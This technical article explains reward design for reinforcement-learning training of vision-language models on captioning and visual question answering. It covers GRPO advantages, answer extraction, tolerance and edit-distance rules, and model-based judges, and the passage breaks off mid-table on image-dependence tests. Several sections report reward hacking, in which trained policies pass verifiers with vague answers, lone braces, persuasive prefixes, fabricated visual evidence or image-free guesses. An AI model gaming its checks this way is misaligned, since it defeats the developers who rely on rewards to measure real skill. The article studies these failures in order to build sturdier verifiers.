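# Verifiable rewards for image captioning and visual question answering

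## Background: training a vision-language model against an automatic check

Image captioning means describing an image in words, and visual question answering (VQA) means answering a question about an image. Vision-language models, which take images and text as input and write text, can do both. Developers increasingly train them for both tasks by reinforcement learning. The model writes several outputs for the same image, an automatic check scores each output, and training makes the high-scoring outputs more likely. The check, or verifier, may be a few lines of code that compare an answer with a stored one, or a second model. Either way, its scores determine what the model learns, and it often doesn't receive the image itself.

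### Captions and answers

In *VQA*, Agrawal, Lu and colleagues (2015) set out the open-ended form of the question-answering task and built a dataset of 204,721 photographs, with three questions per photograph and ten people's answers to each question. Some questions can be answered just by looking at the photograph ("How many bikes are there?"), while others also need outside knowledge ("Is this a vegetarian pizza?"). A survey, *Visual question answering* (2025), lists everyday questions about the colour of a dress, the number of people, who stands on the right and whether there is a dog. Most answers are very short, which makes the task convenient for a program to mark. In the 2015 dataset, 89% were a single word.

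A caption has no such answer key. Annotators for *Microsoft COCO Captions* (2015), a dataset with five human captions for each image, had instructions to describe all the important parts of the scene and leave out unimportant details. Two people can follow those instructions, write quite different sentences and both be right. Agrawal and colleagues preferred VQA partly because evaluating captions automatically was still an open research problem. The difficulty remained ten years later, when *GLM-4.5V and GLM-4.1V-Thinking* (2025), the technical report on two vision-language models, gave video captioning as its example of a task too open-ended for strict evaluation.

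### The training loop

A training step starts with an image and a prompt, either a question or a request for a description. The model in training, called the policy, samples several outputs, called rollouts, for that input. The verifier gives each rollout a numerical reward, and an update to the policy's parameters raises the probability of the rollouts with higher rewards. The next step repeats this with the updated policy, so the verifier always scores new text that no one has screened.

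*Visual-RFT* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) ran this loop on visual tasks such as detecting objects and naming plant species and aircraft types. With about 100 training samples, the loop raised a small model's average accuracy on fine-grained classification from 56.0% to 80.3%. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate the correct answers, lowered accuracy to 51.7% in the same setting. Results like this make the method appealing where labelled images are scarce.

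*GLM-4.5V and GLM-4.1V-Thinking* describes a verifier that extracts the final answer from the rollout, compares it with the reference answer (the stored answer for that question), and returns a reward of 0, 1 or a value in between. Suppose a rollout reasons for two hundred words about a bus stop and ends with "3". If the reference answer is also "3", the verifier returns 1, even if the reasoning describes the image incorrectly, because only the final answer is checked.

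The name for this kind of training is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. It comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on the training of a family of language models, which applied it to mathematics problems and to instructions that a program can check. The older practice, reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a separate reward model on people's preferences between outputs and uses its scores. RLVR keeps the same objective and substitutes a verification function *v* for the reward model. For a prompt *x* and an output *y*, training maximises the average of

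$$v(x,y) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\left[\pi_\theta(y|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\right]$$

where *v* equals a fixed positive number if the output is correct and 0 otherwise. The second term measures how far the policy has drifted from the model it started as, and β sets the price of drifting. The price matters even for mathematics: with a low β the policies in *Tulu 3* drifted further, and their average scores across evaluations usually fell.

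A vision-language model's prompt includes an image as well as text. *HopChain* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) writes the training objective as the expected value of *R(o, a)*, where *o* is the output the policy produces from an image and a question, and *a* is the stored answer. The reward *R* depends only on these two pieces of text, so the same output and stored answer would give the same reward even with a different image.

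### From rewards to updates: GRPO

Many of these systems compute the update with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for a mathematical language model. Its predecessor, PPO, trains an additional network to estimate how much reward to expect on a given input. GRPO drops that network and compares the rollouts for one input with each other. If a group of *G* rollouts earns the rewards *r*₁ to *r*_G, the advantage of rollout *i* is

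$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Training makes a rollout more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. When the reward comes only at the end, as with a final-answer check, every token (word or piece of a word) in the rollout gets the same advantage. So if a rollout describes an object that isn't in the image but still reaches the correct answer, training makes the false description more likely along with the answer.

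In an invented example, a photograph shows five bicycles, the question is "How many bikes are there?", and the policy produces eight rollouts. Three answer "5" and earn a reward of 1, while the other five earn 0. The mean reward is 3/8, or 0.375, and the standard deviation is √(0.375 × 0.625), or about 0.484. Each accepted rollout therefore gets a normalized reward of (1 − 0.375)/0.484, about +1.29, and each rejected one gets (0 − 0.375)/0.484, about −0.77. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, derived the general rule for rewards of 0 and 1. If *p* is the accepted share, accepted rollouts get √((1−p)/p) and rejected ones get −√(p/(1−p)), which gives the same figures here.

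The exact values depend on the convention for computing the standard deviation, as *OR Else* (2026), a paper on a variant of GRPO, points out. *Klear-Reasoner* (2025), a paper on training a reasoning model, divides by the group size, which gives a standard deviation of 0.484. Dividing by one less than the group size gives 0.518, with advantages of about +1.21 and −0.72.

The table applies the first convention to the same question, but this time the verifier makes a mistake. The figures come from arithmetic, not from an experiment.

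| What happens in the group of eight | Accepted | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantage if accepted | Advantage if rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three rollouts are right, no verifier error | 3 | 0.375 | 0.484 | +1.29 | −0.77 |
| Three are right, verifier also accepts a wrong one | 4 | 0.500 | 0.500 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| Three are right, verifier rejects one of them | 2 | 0.250 | 0.433 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
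| None is right, verifier accepts a wrong one | 1 | 0.125 | 0.331 | +2.65 | −0.38 |

In the second row, the wrong rollout's advantage rises from −0.77 to +1.00, while that of each right rollout falls from +1.29 to the same value. A quarter of the group's total upward push now goes to a wrong answer. In the last row, no rollout is right, so without a verifier error all eight rewards would be 0 and the group would contribute no push in either direction. A single mistaken acceptance makes the group push strongly toward the wrong answer. Mistaken acceptances therefore have the largest effect on questions that the policy cannot yet answer.

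### Three questions inside the word "grounded"

Researchers call a text grounded when it is based on the image. (In computer vision, "grounding" also has a narrower meaning, the task of drawing a box around the object a phrase describes.) The term combines three questions that a reward designer has to keep separate: whether the text is true of the image, whether it covers what matters, and whether the model used the image to produce it. This division is meant to help compare verifiers and is not an established taxonomy.

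A photograph of a kitchen shows why they differ. In it, a pan is on fire on the stove, one person stands with her back to it, and there is a white refrigerator. The caption "A kitchen with a white refrigerator" is true but leaves out the fire, which is a serious omission. "A pan burns on the stove while two people talk" mentions the fire but adds a second person who isn't in the photograph. Such an unsupported claim is called a hallucination. If the question is "What colour is the refrigerator?", a model that never received the photograph might well answer "white", because refrigerators often are. That answer is true and complete, but it isn't based on the image.

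Agrawal and colleagues anticipated this last problem. They told question writers to ask only questions that need the image to answer, and they collected guesses from people who had not seen the image to use as plausible wrong options in a multiple-choice version. "White" and "2" were among the ten most common answers in their photographic data, so a model can sometimes guess correctly without the image. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes guessing from language, without using the image, as a primary pattern of reward exploitation in multimodal models.

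An output can also be partly true and partly false. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the trained policy answered a question about a chart correctly and received a high reward, but cited visual evidence that it had fabricated. A check on the final answer cannot distinguish this rollout from one that reached the same answer by reading the chart correctly.

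Each of the three questions requires different information. Checking truth requires comparing the claims with the image. Checking coverage requires a list of what matters for a particular purpose, which somebody has to draw up, since a fire inspector and a kitchen designer would want different captions of the same room. The third question is what caused the text, and the text alone can't answer it, because two models may both write "white", one based on the pixels and the other because it usually gives that answer. An experimenter has to change or remove the image and see whether the answer changes.

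### Why images are harder to check than mathematics or code

Liu and colleagues say that early RLVR work concentrated on mathematics and programming because those fields have clear final answers and test cases. Code is the best suited to automatic checking. Mroueh, who sorts verifiable rewards into answer matching, execution and constraints such as a required format, notes that an interpreter can run the generated program and report whether it passes. Captions cannot be run, and neither can most written solutions in mathematics. But the text of a mathematics problem normally contains everything that determines the answer, so a second solver can settle a dispute by working from the same text. Settling a dispute about a photograph requires looking at it correctly, which is the skill that training is supposed to improve.

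Limited compute adds to the difficulty. Yao and colleagues argue that automated rewards must be practical to compute at scale, so they tend to score what is easy to verify, such as keywords, format or a matching string, rather than visual evidence.

*From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025), a study of verifiers for mathematics, found that a small model fine-tuned as a verifier did well in static tests. But when a policy was trained against it, the policy exploited the verifier's weaknesses and training eventually collapsed.

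Because direct checking is so hard, the verifier usually works from a stand-in for the image. The common ones leave out different things.

| Stand-in | What the verifier compares | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| A stored answer | The final answer with one short text | Other correct wordings, the reasoning, and all of the image outside the question |
| A question set | Answers obtained from the caption with stored answers | Facts that no question covers, and false claims that no question touches |
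| Annotations (boxes, labels, human captions) | Coordinates or statements with what people recorded | Whatever the annotators skipped or had no label for |
| Another model's view | The output with a second model's reading of the image | Whatever the second model misreads, including errors it shares with the policy |

More annotation work can make a stored answer more reliable. For HopChain, several annotators solved each question independently, and Wang and colleagues kept only the questions on which all of them reached the same number. This limits the dataset to questions with an unambiguous numerical answer. For captions, a set of questions is a suitable check. CapRL rewards a caption for enabling a reader who can't see the image to answer questions about the image.

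Annotations work well when the annotators recorded exactly what the task requires. In Visual-RFT, the reward for object detection depends on the area where the policy's box and a human-drawn box overlap, divided by the total area the two boxes cover. Annotations work less well as a record of everything in a scene. The COCO annotators had instructions to skip unimportant details, so a caption may correctly mention a clock on the wall that is missing from all five reference captions.

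Using a model's judgement avoids the need for human labels, but the labels are measurably less accurate. In *VisPlay*, He, Huang and colleagues (2025) had a model write questions about unlabelled images and used the majority vote among its own sampled answers as the stored answer. They estimated, using another model, that 72% of these labels were correct in the first round, 65% in the second and 61% in the third, as the questions grew harder. The average benchmark score of their smallest model still rose from 30.61 to 47.27. This suggests that labels with many errors can be useful for training, at least for a few rounds and when the errors are not all biased in the same direction.

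### Verifier errors and reward hacking

A verifier can make two kinds of error. A false rejection denies reward to a correct output. For example, if the question is "What colour is the wall?" and the stored answer is "white", a strict string comparison rejects "off-white", although Agrawal and colleagues point out that "white", "tan" and "off-white" may all be correct answers to one question. A false acceptance rewards an incorrect output. If the question is "What is on the table?" and the stored answer is "cup", a program that only searches for the stored string accepts the wrong answer "a cupcake". *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) calls these errors false negatives and false positives and gives each its own rate, since both can bias the training signal.

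In these definitions, an answer is right if it is true of the image, whether or not it matches the stored answer. If an annotator counted four bicycles in an image that shows five, even a flawless string comparison falsely accepts "4" and falsely rejects "5".

Loosening the comparison means fewer correct answers are rejected but tends to let more wrong ones through, and how strict it should be depends on the task. *GLM-4.5V and GLM-4.1V-Thinking* gives the example of "43" and "43.0", which are the same answer to a math problem but different answers when the task is to transcribe the text in an image.

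To measure how often rewarded outputs are good, researchers use an oracle, which is a stronger and more expensive check. For the bicycles, it could be a person counting them in the photograph, but for a whole training run it is usually a large model. *From Accuracy to Robustness* used GPT-4o on 1,000 training questions at each saved stage of training to find where its judgements differed from the training reward. Yao and colleagues used Qwen3-VL-235B, a large vision-language model, which they call a proxy for human judgement. A model can also miscount the bicycles, so agreement with it is good evidence, but not proof, that an output is correct.

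Reward hacking occurs when the policy gains reward through the verifier's errors without doing the task better. In pilot experiments for the GLM models, after more than 500 training iterations, a policy answered a counting question with "a correct number between 0 and 10". Some verifiers built on language models accepted this answer, even though it contains no count.

The way GRPO calculates advantages suggests how a model comes to repeat a phrase that passed the verifier by luck. If one rollout in a group of eight uses the phrase and passes while the other seven fail, it gets an advantage of +2.65, and later groups will probably contain the phrase more often. Once all eight rollouts use it and the verifier accepts them all, their rewards are equal and every advantage is zero, so the reward does nothing to discourage the phrase.

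Reward hacking can raise the reward far more than accuracy. When Yao and colleagues trained a policy on chart questions with a reward for format alone, the reward grew 4.7-fold while accuracy grew 1.1-fold. A weak verifier for one task can also harm performance on other tasks. In one GLM training run, the verifier for science and mathematics was carefully tuned, but the one for questions about several images was not. The policy learned shortcuts that repeatedly exploited the weaker verifier, and after step 150 the science and mathematics reward stopped growing and scores on the related benchmarks dropped sharply.

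## Checking an answer against a reference answer

A verifier for question answering extracts the final answer from the rollout, normalises it and the reference answer to remove trivial differences, compares the two, and turns the result into a reward. Most design effort goes into the comparison, but a correct answer can also lose its reward because the verifier fails to extract it or to remove a trailing full stop.

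### Extracting and normalising the answer

A rollout that reasons about a chart may contain a dozen numbers, and the verifier has to pick out the one that is the answer. A second language model can extract it, which lets the policy write in its usual style. *GLM-4.5V and GLM-4.1V-Thinking* reports that this worked for simple academic questions, where the answer is usually a single number, but was often inaccurate across the team's full range of visual tasks. Extraction was even less reliable when the answer section repeated itself or ran very long. The team therefore required the policy to mark its final answer, and compared only the marked text with the reference answer.

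Many earlier systems mark the answer with LaTeX's `\boxed` command. The GLM team found this hard to parse when the answer is code, such as a function call, so they added a pair of answer markers to the model's vocabulary and allowed only one marked answer per response.

A designer also has to decide what happens when the marker is missing. In *ARS-VLM* (2026), a paper on a training method for vision-language models, the verifier takes the last complete box in the output and gives a reward of 0 if there is none. A rollout that counts the bicycles correctly but omits the box gets the same reward as one that miscounts. The evaluation procedure in *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use* (2026) is more lenient. It looks for the last pair of answer tags and, if there is none, the last box.

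Sarch, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Vero*, an open recipe for training visual reasoning models, reward the format separately. Leaving aside a penalty for overlong responses, their reward is

$$R = 0.8\,R_{\mathrm{acc}} + 0.2\,R_{\mathrm{fmt}}$$

where *R*_acc scores the answer and *R*_fmt scores the layout. For short answers, the layout score is 1 if the response has the required structure and exactly one box, 0.5 if the box is missing or appears more than once, and 0 if the structure is broken. A wrong answer in perfect format earns 0.2. This does little harm once every rollout follows the format, because the whole group then receives the same 0.2 and subtracting the group's mean removes it. The condition on repeated boxes is useful for another reason. A verifier that accepted a match in any of several boxes would reward a policy for boxing several guesses.

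The next step is to normalise the answer. *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use* strips whitespace and trailing punctuation, converts the answer to lower case, and reduces a multiple-choice response to its option letter. Reference answers need similar treatment. Sarch and colleagues used a language model to remove units and currency symbols from theirs and convert numbers to decimals, and they dropped questions whose answers didn't fit a supported form. This raised the average score after training from 62.5 to 64.6 on questions about knowledge and recognition, but made almost no difference on charts and science.

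Small lapses in normalisation can cause most of a verifier's false rejections. *Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) audited four verifiers for text mathematics by rewriting reference answers in ways that cannot change their meaning, such as adding a newline, so every rejection was false. The verifiers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewritten answers. For the default configuration of math-verify, a widely used checker from Hugging Face, whitespace and punctuation accounted for 93.0% of the failures. Another verifier returned no verdict on 12.7% of the rewritten answers and accepted all the others. A training system that records a crash as a reward of 0 would turn each missing verdict into a false rejection. The audit involved no training and covered only differences of form, so its percentages don't predict how often a real policy would be denied a reward for a correct answer.

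### A comparison rule for each type of answer

Multiple choice is the simplest case, since the verifier compares one letter with another, but a policy can earn rewards by guessing. With four options, a random guess is right a quarter of the time, so a group of eight rollouts that all guess has a 90% chance of containing at least one rewarded answer (1 − 0.75⁸). For yes-or-no questions the chance is 99.6%. *SynthRL* (Wu, Ni and colleagues, 2025), a method for generating harder training questions, converted multiple-choice questions to free-form answers and removed yes-or-no questions so that random guesses could not pass its checks. The GLM team also rewrote multiple-choice questions as fill-in-the-blank ones. Neither change stops a policy from giving a likely answer without using the image, so a separate test is needed for that.

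A count should match exactly, because 4 is wrong if there are five bicycles. Measured quantities are different, since even a careful person reading an unlabelled bar may not be able to tell 48 from 48.3. A tolerance rule accepts the answer *p* for the reference answer *a* if

$$\frac{|p-a|}{|a|} \le \varepsilon$$

Relaxed accuracy, the standard metric for the ChartQA benchmark, allows numbers to differ from the reference answer by up to 5% and requires an exact match for text. If the reference answer is 48, any answer from 45.6 to 50.4 counts as correct.

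A relative tolerance widens as the reference answer grows, so it starts accepting wrong answers once the reference answer reaches a predictable size. One of the verifiers in Xin's audit had a tolerance of 0.0001. It rejected every answer that was off by one when the reference answer was below 10,000, and accepted every such answer from 10,000 up. With a tolerance of 5%, the threshold is 20, where 19 and 21 both pass. The rule is useless for years, because if the reference answer is 2019, every year from 1919 to 2119 passes. The GLM verifier for charts excludes years from its tolerance. The formula also fails when the reference answer is 0, because it divides by 0. *ARS-VLM* avoids this by accepting a difference of up to 0.001 or 0.001|*a*|, whichever is larger.

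These mistakes recur every time the same near miss appears, so a policy can learn them. One of the deliberately faulty verifiers in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), a study of how systematic verifier errors affect training, rewarded near misses, defined as wrong answers whose relative error fell below a threshold.

For text that the policy reads from an image, the usual measure is edit distance, the number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one string into the other. The GLM reward is

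$$R = 1 - \frac{d(p,a)}{\max(|p|,|a|)}$$

where *d* is the edit distance and |*p*| and |*a*| are here the lengths of the two strings. ANLS (average normalised Levenshtein similarity), a common metric for questions about text in documents and street scenes, uses the same ratio with a cut-off. If the distance is at least half the length of the longer string, the score is 0. When a question has several reference answers, ANLS takes the best match, and it averages the scores over all questions.

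Partial credit makes more sense for a long transcription, where one wrong letter leaves most of the text correct, than for a price or a registration number. If a tag reads "£1,250" and the policy answers "£1,260", the answer is false but still earns a reward of 0.83, because five of the six characters are correct. Exact-match scoring would give it 0.

Short open answers vary more in wording. Agrawal and colleagues, who had collected ten people's answers to every question, scored an answer by the number of people *n* who had given it:

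$$\mathrm{score} = \min\left(\frac{n}{3},\,1\right)$$

Suppose six people call a wall "white", three say "off-white" and one says "cream". The first two answers score 1 and "cream" scores 1/3. (The standard evaluation code averages over the ten ways of leaving out one person, so an answer that matches one, two or three people scores 0.3, 0.6 or 0.9.) The score allows for reasonable disagreement, but it measures agreement with people rather than truth, so a mistake that three people share still scores almost full marks. It also requires many answers per question. With fewer answers, a designer can store a set of acceptable strings and count a match with any of them as correct, as Sarch and colleagues do for synonyms.

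Lists raise the question of order. When the order matters, Sarch and colleagues give full reward for the exact sequence and a partial reward, discounted by a factor of 0.2, for the right items in the wrong order. When it doesn't matter, a common measure is

$$F_1 = \frac{2m}{|P|+|A|}$$

where *m* is the number of matching items and |*P*| and |*A*| are the lengths of the two lists. If the reference answer lists apples, bananas and pears, and the policy answers "apples, bananas, grapes, oranges", the score is 4/7, or 0.57. Dividing by both lengths penalises missing items as well as invented ones. A score that only counted how many reference items appeared would give full marks to a policy that named every fruit it could. Sarch and colleagues avoided the problem in their chart, science and knowledge questions by removing those with several values in the answer.

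### Fitting the rule to the task

These rules can give very different rewards for the same answer, as with the GLM team's pair "43" and "43.0". If the reference answer is "43.0" and the policy answers "43", a numerical comparison gives a reward of 1, which is right for a calculation. But if the question asks what a digital display reads, the answer is missing two of the four characters. The GLM edit-distance reward is then 0.5, and ANLS gives 0 because the edit distance has reached half the length of the longer string.

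The team's reward system uses shared functions to check the format, extract the marked answer and test for an exact match, and it has a separate module for each domain. The modules for question answering work as follows.

| Domain | How the GLM system scores an answer |
|---|---|
| Mathematics | Numbers within a tolerance; other answers by exact match or a model's judgement |
| Physics and chemistry | As in mathematics, but a model decides if the answer has units |
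| Charts | Numbers within a tolerance, except years; text by exact match, then by a model |
| Text in images | Edit distance, with partial credit |
| General visual questions | Exact match, then a model if that fails |
| Long documents | A model compares the meaning |

The GLM team recommends writing unit tests for each module, based on the outputs that policies typically produce in that domain, and revising the verifier until it passes them. Each test consists of a reference answer, a candidate answer and the reward that the verifier should return. For example, the tests could require full reward for "43" against "43.0" in the mathematics module but less than full reward in the text-reading module. Xin's method can supply many such tests, because each rewritten reference answer comes with a known correct verdict. Rewrites that change the meaning, such as adding 1 to a number, test whether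 the verifier accepts wrong answers.

Sarch and colleagues compared a model trained with ten reward functions, each for a particular type of answer or task, with one trained using math-verify alone. The first averaged 57.2 over 30 benchmarks and the second 51.8, slightly below the untrained model's 52.4. Captioning and instruction following account for about 3.6 of the 5.4-point difference, as calculated from the published scores. Math-verify is poorly suited to those tasks, and the score on them fell to 34.3 when it was the only reward. Compared with math-verify alone, the ten functions raised scores by 3.4 points on knowledge and recognition and 4.0 on locating, counting and searching, but only 0.5 on charts and text reading. The gain on charts is probably small partly because filtering had already removed training examples whose answers a number parser or string match couldn't handle.

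### Using a model to compare answers

Rules fail when two answers mean the same thing but share few words, such as "leaning against the wall" and "propped up by the side of the house". A model-based verifier handles these cases by giving a language model the question, the reference answer and the policy's answer, and asking whether the two answers agree. The verifier normally uses only text.

The judging prompt can set different standards for different questions. *VISTAQA* (2026), a benchmark that requires an answer and the image regions that support it, has the judge accept paraphrases but reject incomplete or overly vague answers. Counts must match exactly. For text in an image, the judge may ignore differences in capitalization and minor punctuation, but not a wrong character. If the question concerns something that isn't in the image, the answer must clearly say so or say that the image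 doesn't give enough information to answer.

The instruction about vague answers guards against replies like "a correct number between 0 and 10", which some model-based verifiers accepted as correct in the GLM pilot experiments. A question about a relativistic speed drew a similar reply, "a velocity very close to the speed of light". Neither reply contradicts the reference answer. If the stored count is 7, for example, the correct number does lie between 0 and 10, so a model that checks for conflicts in meaning finds none. But the reply gives no specific value, and a program that tries to read it as a number would reject it. The problem appeared only after more than 500 iterations, so a shorter pilot run might have missed it.

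Model-based verifiers can be quite accurate on ordinary answers. *What Does Your Short-Answer VQA Score Actually Measure?* (2026) applied a text-only judge to 36,357 answers that benchmarks had marked as wrong, all from open-weight models. Against the majority verdict of human annotators, the judge had a precision of 97.6% (the share of accepted answers that were right) and a recall of 95.5% (the share of right answers that it accepted). Its agreement with the annotators, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.917, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Its agreement with a second judge was lower, at 0.760, so the choice of model makes a difference.

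Medical questions gave weaker results. In *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026), an expert labelled 125 answers that GPT-5 and two Qwen models had judged. The models disagreed on 55 of them. In 27 of these, GPT-5 rejected an answer that both Qwen models accepted, and the expert agreed with the Qwen models in 23 of the 27. Although GPT-5 is a stronger general model, it was too strict to be a better judge here. The paper reports a precision of 0.906 and a recall of 0.753 for its judge, so the judge rejected about a quarter of the correct answers.

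A judge that doesn't receive the image cannot correct a mistake in the reference answer or check whether a paraphrase is true of the image. If the reference answer is "dog" and the policy answers "puppy", a lenient judge may accept the answer even though the photograph shows an old dog. The quality of the reference answers therefore limits every verifier of this kind. Sarch and colleagues inspected about 50 examples from each candidate dataset and required an annotation error rate below 5%. A dataset close to that limit would reward the wrong answer on almost one question in twenty, even if the judge compared every answer with its reference correctly.

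### Training against a model-based verifier

In the 2026 tests, judges of visual answers scored finished models. *From Accuracy to Robustness* examined what happens when a policy trains against the verifier for hundreds of iterations. Its questions are mathematical and have no images, so its error rates don't carry over directly to visual questions, but the verifier works the same way, by comparing a short answer with a reference answer.

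The first part of the study measured verifiers on a fixed set of answers. It drew 1,000 questions from each of four datasets and collected 8,000 responses, which GPT-4o labelled as right or wrong. Two people checked a sample of 1,000 labels, including some from a science dataset, and agreed closely with GPT-4o (kappa 0.93). On responses from a strong reasoning model, three widely used rule-based verifiers had a precision of about 99% or more, meaning that nearly all the answers they accepted were right. Their reported average recall was 86%, so they rejected 14% of right answers. One rejected answer was "45°", where the reference answer was π/4.

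Averaging the paper's detailed results for the simplest verifier, which mainly compares strings, gives the same 14%. The two verifiers that can interpret mathematical notation rejected 7% to 8% of right answers. On a dataset of general science questions, whose answers are more varied, all three rejected between 42% and 65%. Open questions about images probably resemble that dataset more than they resemble mathematics.

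To recover correct answers that the rules had rejected, the researchers added a model that checks only the answers the rules reject. They then trained a 7-billion-parameter language model with GRPO. With rules alone, its best average score on six mathematics benchmarks was 55.0. Adding a small general-purpose reasoning model as the second stage raised this to 57.3 and lengthened training by 25.7%. Evidently, false rejections had limited the policy's performance, and more training with the same rules didn't make up for them.

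A better verifier should have helped further, so the researchers fine-tuned the same small model on about 20,000 verification examples. On the difficult answers that the rules had rejected, its average recall rose from 0.49 to 0.62 and its precision from 0.68 to 0.73. Using the fine-tuned model in the hybrid also appeared safe. On test answers from the dataset used for training, the hybrid had a precision of 98.3% and a recall of 97.3%, compared with 98.6% and 96.8% without fine-tuning.

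After about 450 iterations, the reward from the fine-tuned verifier rose sharply, but the oracle reward from GPT-4o did not, and it later fell steeply. The policy had learned to pass the verifier by submitting a single character such as "{" or a long run of meaningless text. Accuracy eventually collapsed. Even the best checkpoint scored 55.6, barely above rules alone. On a second mathematics dataset, training with the fine-tuned verifier gave a score of 55.5, compared with 58.7 for rules. On science questions it gave 35.9, slightly below the policy's 36.4 before training.

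The static test missed this because it contained only genuine attempts at the questions. A verifier can be right on 98% of the genuine attempts it accepts and still accept a lone opening brace as a correct answer, and training rewards the model for finding such errors. The researchers therefore constructed 13 kinds of fake answer for 471 questions and counted how often each verifier accepted them. Some results are below.

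| Verifier | Accepts empty symbols | Accepts persuasive prefixes |
|---|---|---|
| Small reasoning model, 1.5 billion parameters | 23.6% | 21.7% |
| The same model after fine-tuning | 29.5% | 35.0% |
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion parameters | 0.4% | 1.3% |
| xVerify, 3 billion parameters | 0.2% | 0.2% |

A persuasive prefix is text that asserts the answer is correct. Larger models usually accepted fewer fake answers, but a 72-billion-parameter model specialised in mathematics still accepted 37.8% of those that consisted of an explanation. xVerify is a discriminative verifier, which outputs its verdict directly, whereas generative verifiers write out their reasoning first. The researchers suggest that this reasoning gives a fake answer more opportunity to influence the verdict. They also trained a policy with xVerify in the hybrid, and its reward stayed within 0.004 of the oracle's throughout, with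 no late collapse. This result is encouraging but comes from a single training run.

The small model without fine-tuning, in the first row of the table, accepted almost a quarter of the empty symbols, yet the policy trained against it did not exploit this. The researchers hypothesize that the policy was not strong enough to find the weakness. If so, a verifier that was safe for one policy may fail with a more capable one, and a training run without exploitation is weaker evidence of the verifier's safety than it seems.

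### Eight answers to one chart question

An invented example shows how the errors differ. A bar chart of a company's revenue has 46.5 printed above the bar for 2018 and 48 above the bar for 2019. The question is "What was the revenue in 2019, in millions of dollars?", and the reference answer is "48". Exact match compares the strings without normalising them. The tolerance rule tries to parse the whole answer as a number and allows a difference of 5%. The last column gives hypothetical verdicts from a model with the weaknesses that the GLM team and *From Accuracy to Robustness* observed.

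| Policy's answer | Status | Exact match | Tolerance of 5% | Model-based verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | Right | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |
| 48.0 | Right | False rejection | Accepts | Accepts |
| $48 million | Right | False rejection | False rejection | Accepts |
| forty-eight | Right | False rejection | False rejection | Accepts |
| 46.5 | Wrong, the value for 2018 | Rejects | False acceptance | Rejects |
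| 84 | Wrong, digits reversed | Rejects | Rejects | Rejects |
| a value between 40 and 50 | Wrong, no specific value | Rejects | Rejects | False acceptance |
| { | Wrong, no answer at all | Rejects | Rejects | False acceptance |

Better normalisation would remove the false rejections in the third and fourth rows, but it would not help with "46.5". There the policy has read the wrong bar, and the tolerance rule rewards a visual mistake that training ought to discourage. A designer could avoid this by allowing a tolerance only when the reader has to estimate the value from the axis, and requiring an exact numerical match when the chart prints the value.

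A hybrid accepts an answer if either stage accepts it, so it wrongly accepts every answer that either stage would wrongly accept. Exact match followed by the model would accept all four right answers, plus the vague range and the brace. The tolerance rule followed by the model would also accept "46.5".

One remedy is to check answers before they reach the model. If the reference answer is a number, the verifier can reject any answer that doesn't contain exactly one number. This blocks the vague range, which contains two numbers, and the brace, which contains none. It would also have blocked both of the GLM team's examples. However, "forty-eight" fails too unless the normaliser converts number words to digits.

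### Choosing between rules, models and a combination

*From Accuracy to Robustness* advises using rules where they have both high precision and high recall, adding a model where effective rules are lacking, and preferring a discriminative model to a generative one. In visual question answering, rules work well for answers such as option letters, counts, numbers printed in the image and short transcriptions. For these answers, careful normalisation matters more than a sophisticated comparison method.

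Designers can change questions so that a rule can check more of the answers. Wang and colleagues wrote every HopChain question to end in a single number, and Wu and colleagues replaced option letters with free-form answers. But the policy then trains only on questions whose answers a rule can check, which leaves out ones like "Why is the woman looking at the stove?" that have no numerical answer.

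For short open answers, the best-supported choice is the hybrid, in which rules make as many of the rejections as possible before the model judges the remaining answers. How lenient the model should be depends on which error does more harm. *From Accuracy to Robustness* reports that false rejections become more common as the policy improves, because stronger models solve questions whose answers are harder to match. But a false rejection only withholds reward from a right answer, and other rollouts in the group may still earn it. A false acceptance can teach the policy a phrase that the verifier accepts on every question, so a verifier for long training runs should be too strict rather than too lenient.

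## Testing whether a right answer depended on the image

Rewarding correct answers also rewards correct guesses made without using the image, and guesses are often correct. The question's wording can strongly suggest the answer, as in "What sport is the man with the tennis racket playing?" A list of options may contain only one plausible answer, and common knowledge is enough to answer questions like what colour a banana is.

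### What a policy earns without looking

Let *a* be a policy's accuracy with the image and *b* its accuracy without it. If each right answer earns a reward of 1, the policy would still earn *b* on average by ignoring every image, so using the images adds only *a* − *b*. If *a* is 0.8 and *b* is 0.6, the policy could earn three quarters of its reward without using the images.

GRPO also reinforces correct guesses. If five of eight rollouts reach the right answer, two by reading the image and three by guessing, all five get the same advantage of +0.77.

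*Same Reward, Different Skills* (2026) measured how much a policy can learn without seeing the images. It trained models on Geometry3K, a dataset of geometry problems with diagrams, after replacing every training image with a grey canvas, and then tested them with the real diagrams. A model with 3 billion parameters still gained about half as much as it did from training with real images, and one with 7 billion gained nearly four fifths as much. Some of these "blind gains" may come from better algebra or answer formatting rather than guesswork, but none can come from learning to read diagrams. Even with real images, the ability to locate and read visual targets could decline while the benchmark gains remained, if training was prolonged and also updated the vision encoder (the part of the model that processes the image).

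*Thinking with Deltas* (2026) found an average accuracy of 56.3% in a text-only setting and 55.8% with images. The half-point difference is too small to show that images reduce accuracy, but it suggests that they contributed very little to those scores. On MathVista, a benchmark of visual mathematics problems, replacing the images with blank frames raised accuracy from 61.9% to 65.4%.

### Four ways to change the input

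An experimenter can test whether an answer depended on the image by changing the input and checking whether the answer changes. The table shows four such tests applied to a photograph of five bicycles and the question "How many bikes are there?"

| Test | Change to the input | Answer from a model that uses the image |
|---|---|---|
| Blank image | A uniform grey picture replaces the photograph | A guess, or a statement that no bikes are visible |
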